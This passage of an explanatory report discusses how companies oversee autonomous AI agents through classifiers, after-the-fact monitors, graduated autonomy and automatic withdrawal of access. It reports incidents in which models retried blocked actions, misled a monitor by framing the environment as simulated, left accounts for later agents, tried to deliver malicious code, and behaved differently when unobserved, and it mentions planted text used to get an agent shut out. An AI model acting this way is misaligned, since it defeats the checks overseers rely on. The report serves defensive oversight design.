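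Other people argue that automatic enforcement must replace human approval. This is hard to dispute for large numbers of agents, which take more actions than people can review, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already moving that way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live classifier that blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's long-term aim is automatic shutdown for severe problems.

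How well this works depends on what does the enforcing. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents to see how many of the model's actions Claude Code's approval classifier would have blocked:

| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have blocked |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

A few blocks may be enough if the agent then gives up, as Opus 4.7 generally did, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. The 7% may be low because Anthropic tells the classifier not to interfere with hacking exercises, and this one looked like an ordinary exercise.

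Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning isn't always better, because the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model described the harm in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act if either run flags an action.

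Both companies report that their newest monitors would have caught these incidents, but they built or improved those monitors after studying the same incidents, so the monitors may miss a different kind. Automatic enforcement is most reliable when it applies a fixed rule to a fact, such as the version number in a rollback request. When it depends on a model's judgement, it is faster than a person and apparently more accurate with routine commands, but a misleading explanation can still lead to the wrong decision.

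The most radical position is that current guardrails will need replacing because engineers designed them for one agent doing one task with a person nearby. This is true of some guardrails. A person can't approve every action of 100 agents, and permissions set separately for each agent don't account for agents that pool what they find. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

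But most of the incidents happened where a familiar control was missing, switched off or badly configured. Even OpenAI's response relies largely on familiar measures: stricter isolation, less internet access, closer monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a run. The evidence supports changing how companies apply these controls more than abandoning them. A company should assume that agents with access to the same service can communicate through it, and retest its boundaries whenever a stronger model arrives.

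### Widening and withdrawing access

Graduated autonomy puts the first position into practice. The agent gets more freedom with one kind of action at a time, once there is evidence that it handles that action well, and loses that freedom if something goes wrong. Microsoft's advice to watch an agent in Review mode for a few weeks is a simple version of this.

The number of reviewed actions is a better measure than the number of weeks. By the earlier calculation, the shop should ask for approval when the expected loss that a review prevents, *q × p × L*, exceeds the cost of waiting, *w*. So it can let the agent act alone once it is confident that the chance of a wrong action, *p*, is below *w ÷ (q × L)*. If an agent has taken *n* actions of the same kind without a mistake, a common statistical rule puts *p* below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Combining the two gives the number of correct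 actions the shop needs to see first:

*n = 3 × q × L ÷ w*

With the invented figures from the shop's earlier calculation, where the reviewer notices 70% of mistakes:

| Action | Loss if wrong (*L*) | Cost of waiting (*w*) | Correct actions needed (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back at 3 a.m. | $20,000 | $3,000 | 14 |
| Roll back at 3 p.m. | $20,000 | $300 | 140 |
| Delete a storage volume | $5 million | $3,000 | 3,500 |

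The agent could qualify to roll back at night fairly soon. It would practically never qualify to delete, which is another reason to leave the deletion tool unconnected. A single mistake would raise the 14 to about 22.

A rollback should count as correct only if somebody checked the result afterwards. An engineer's approval isn't enough, since people approve most of what they see. If the shop has only three bad releases a year, it would need nearly five years to see 14 rollbacks. It could get there sooner by staging outages on a copy of its systems, where it could also test how the agent handles planted log entries.

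The calculation assumes that future outages will resemble past ones, but an attacker will look for the exception. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way with and without a reviewer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what a model reveals can depend on who it expects to see them. The shop should therefore use a good record to widen the agent's access only up to the fixed limit it has set, not to raise that limit.

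An agent's track record also becomes much less useful when its model changes. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. An update could just as easily increase the rate. The shop could keep a fixed set of staged outages and run the agent through them after every update before restoring its autonomy.

Withdrawal should be quicker than widening and need less evidence. People should decide to widen access, because they can take their time and consider what the record leaves out. The gateway should withdraw it automatically:

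| Event | Response at the shop |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to use a credential or address outside its task | It can only read, and the engineer gets a call |
| A second repair fails | No further changes for this alert |
| The model, a tool or the instructions change | Rollbacks need approval until the agent passes the staged outages |
| The monitoring stops working | No changes |
| An engineer later finds that a rollback was wrong | Rollbacks need approval until someone has fixed the cause |
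| Requests arrive faster than people can read them | The shop runs fewer agents or gives them narrower tasks |

The last row matters most for a company with 100 agents. When approval requests queue up, reviewers tend to approve them faster and with less attention, so agents end up with wider access than anyone decided to give them.

Withdrawing an agent's access can also do harm. If the gateway cuts off the agent because of a false alarm at 3:06 a.m. and the outage lasts half an hour longer, the shop loses $9,000. If a company's agents all use the same model, a serious fault in one is a reason to restrict all of them, so a hundred agents may stop working at once. An attacker could also plant text that prompts the agent to try a forbidden tool, in order to get it shut out during an outage. The shop therefore needs a way to roll back the checkout without the agent, such as a tested script that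 the engineer can start from a phone.
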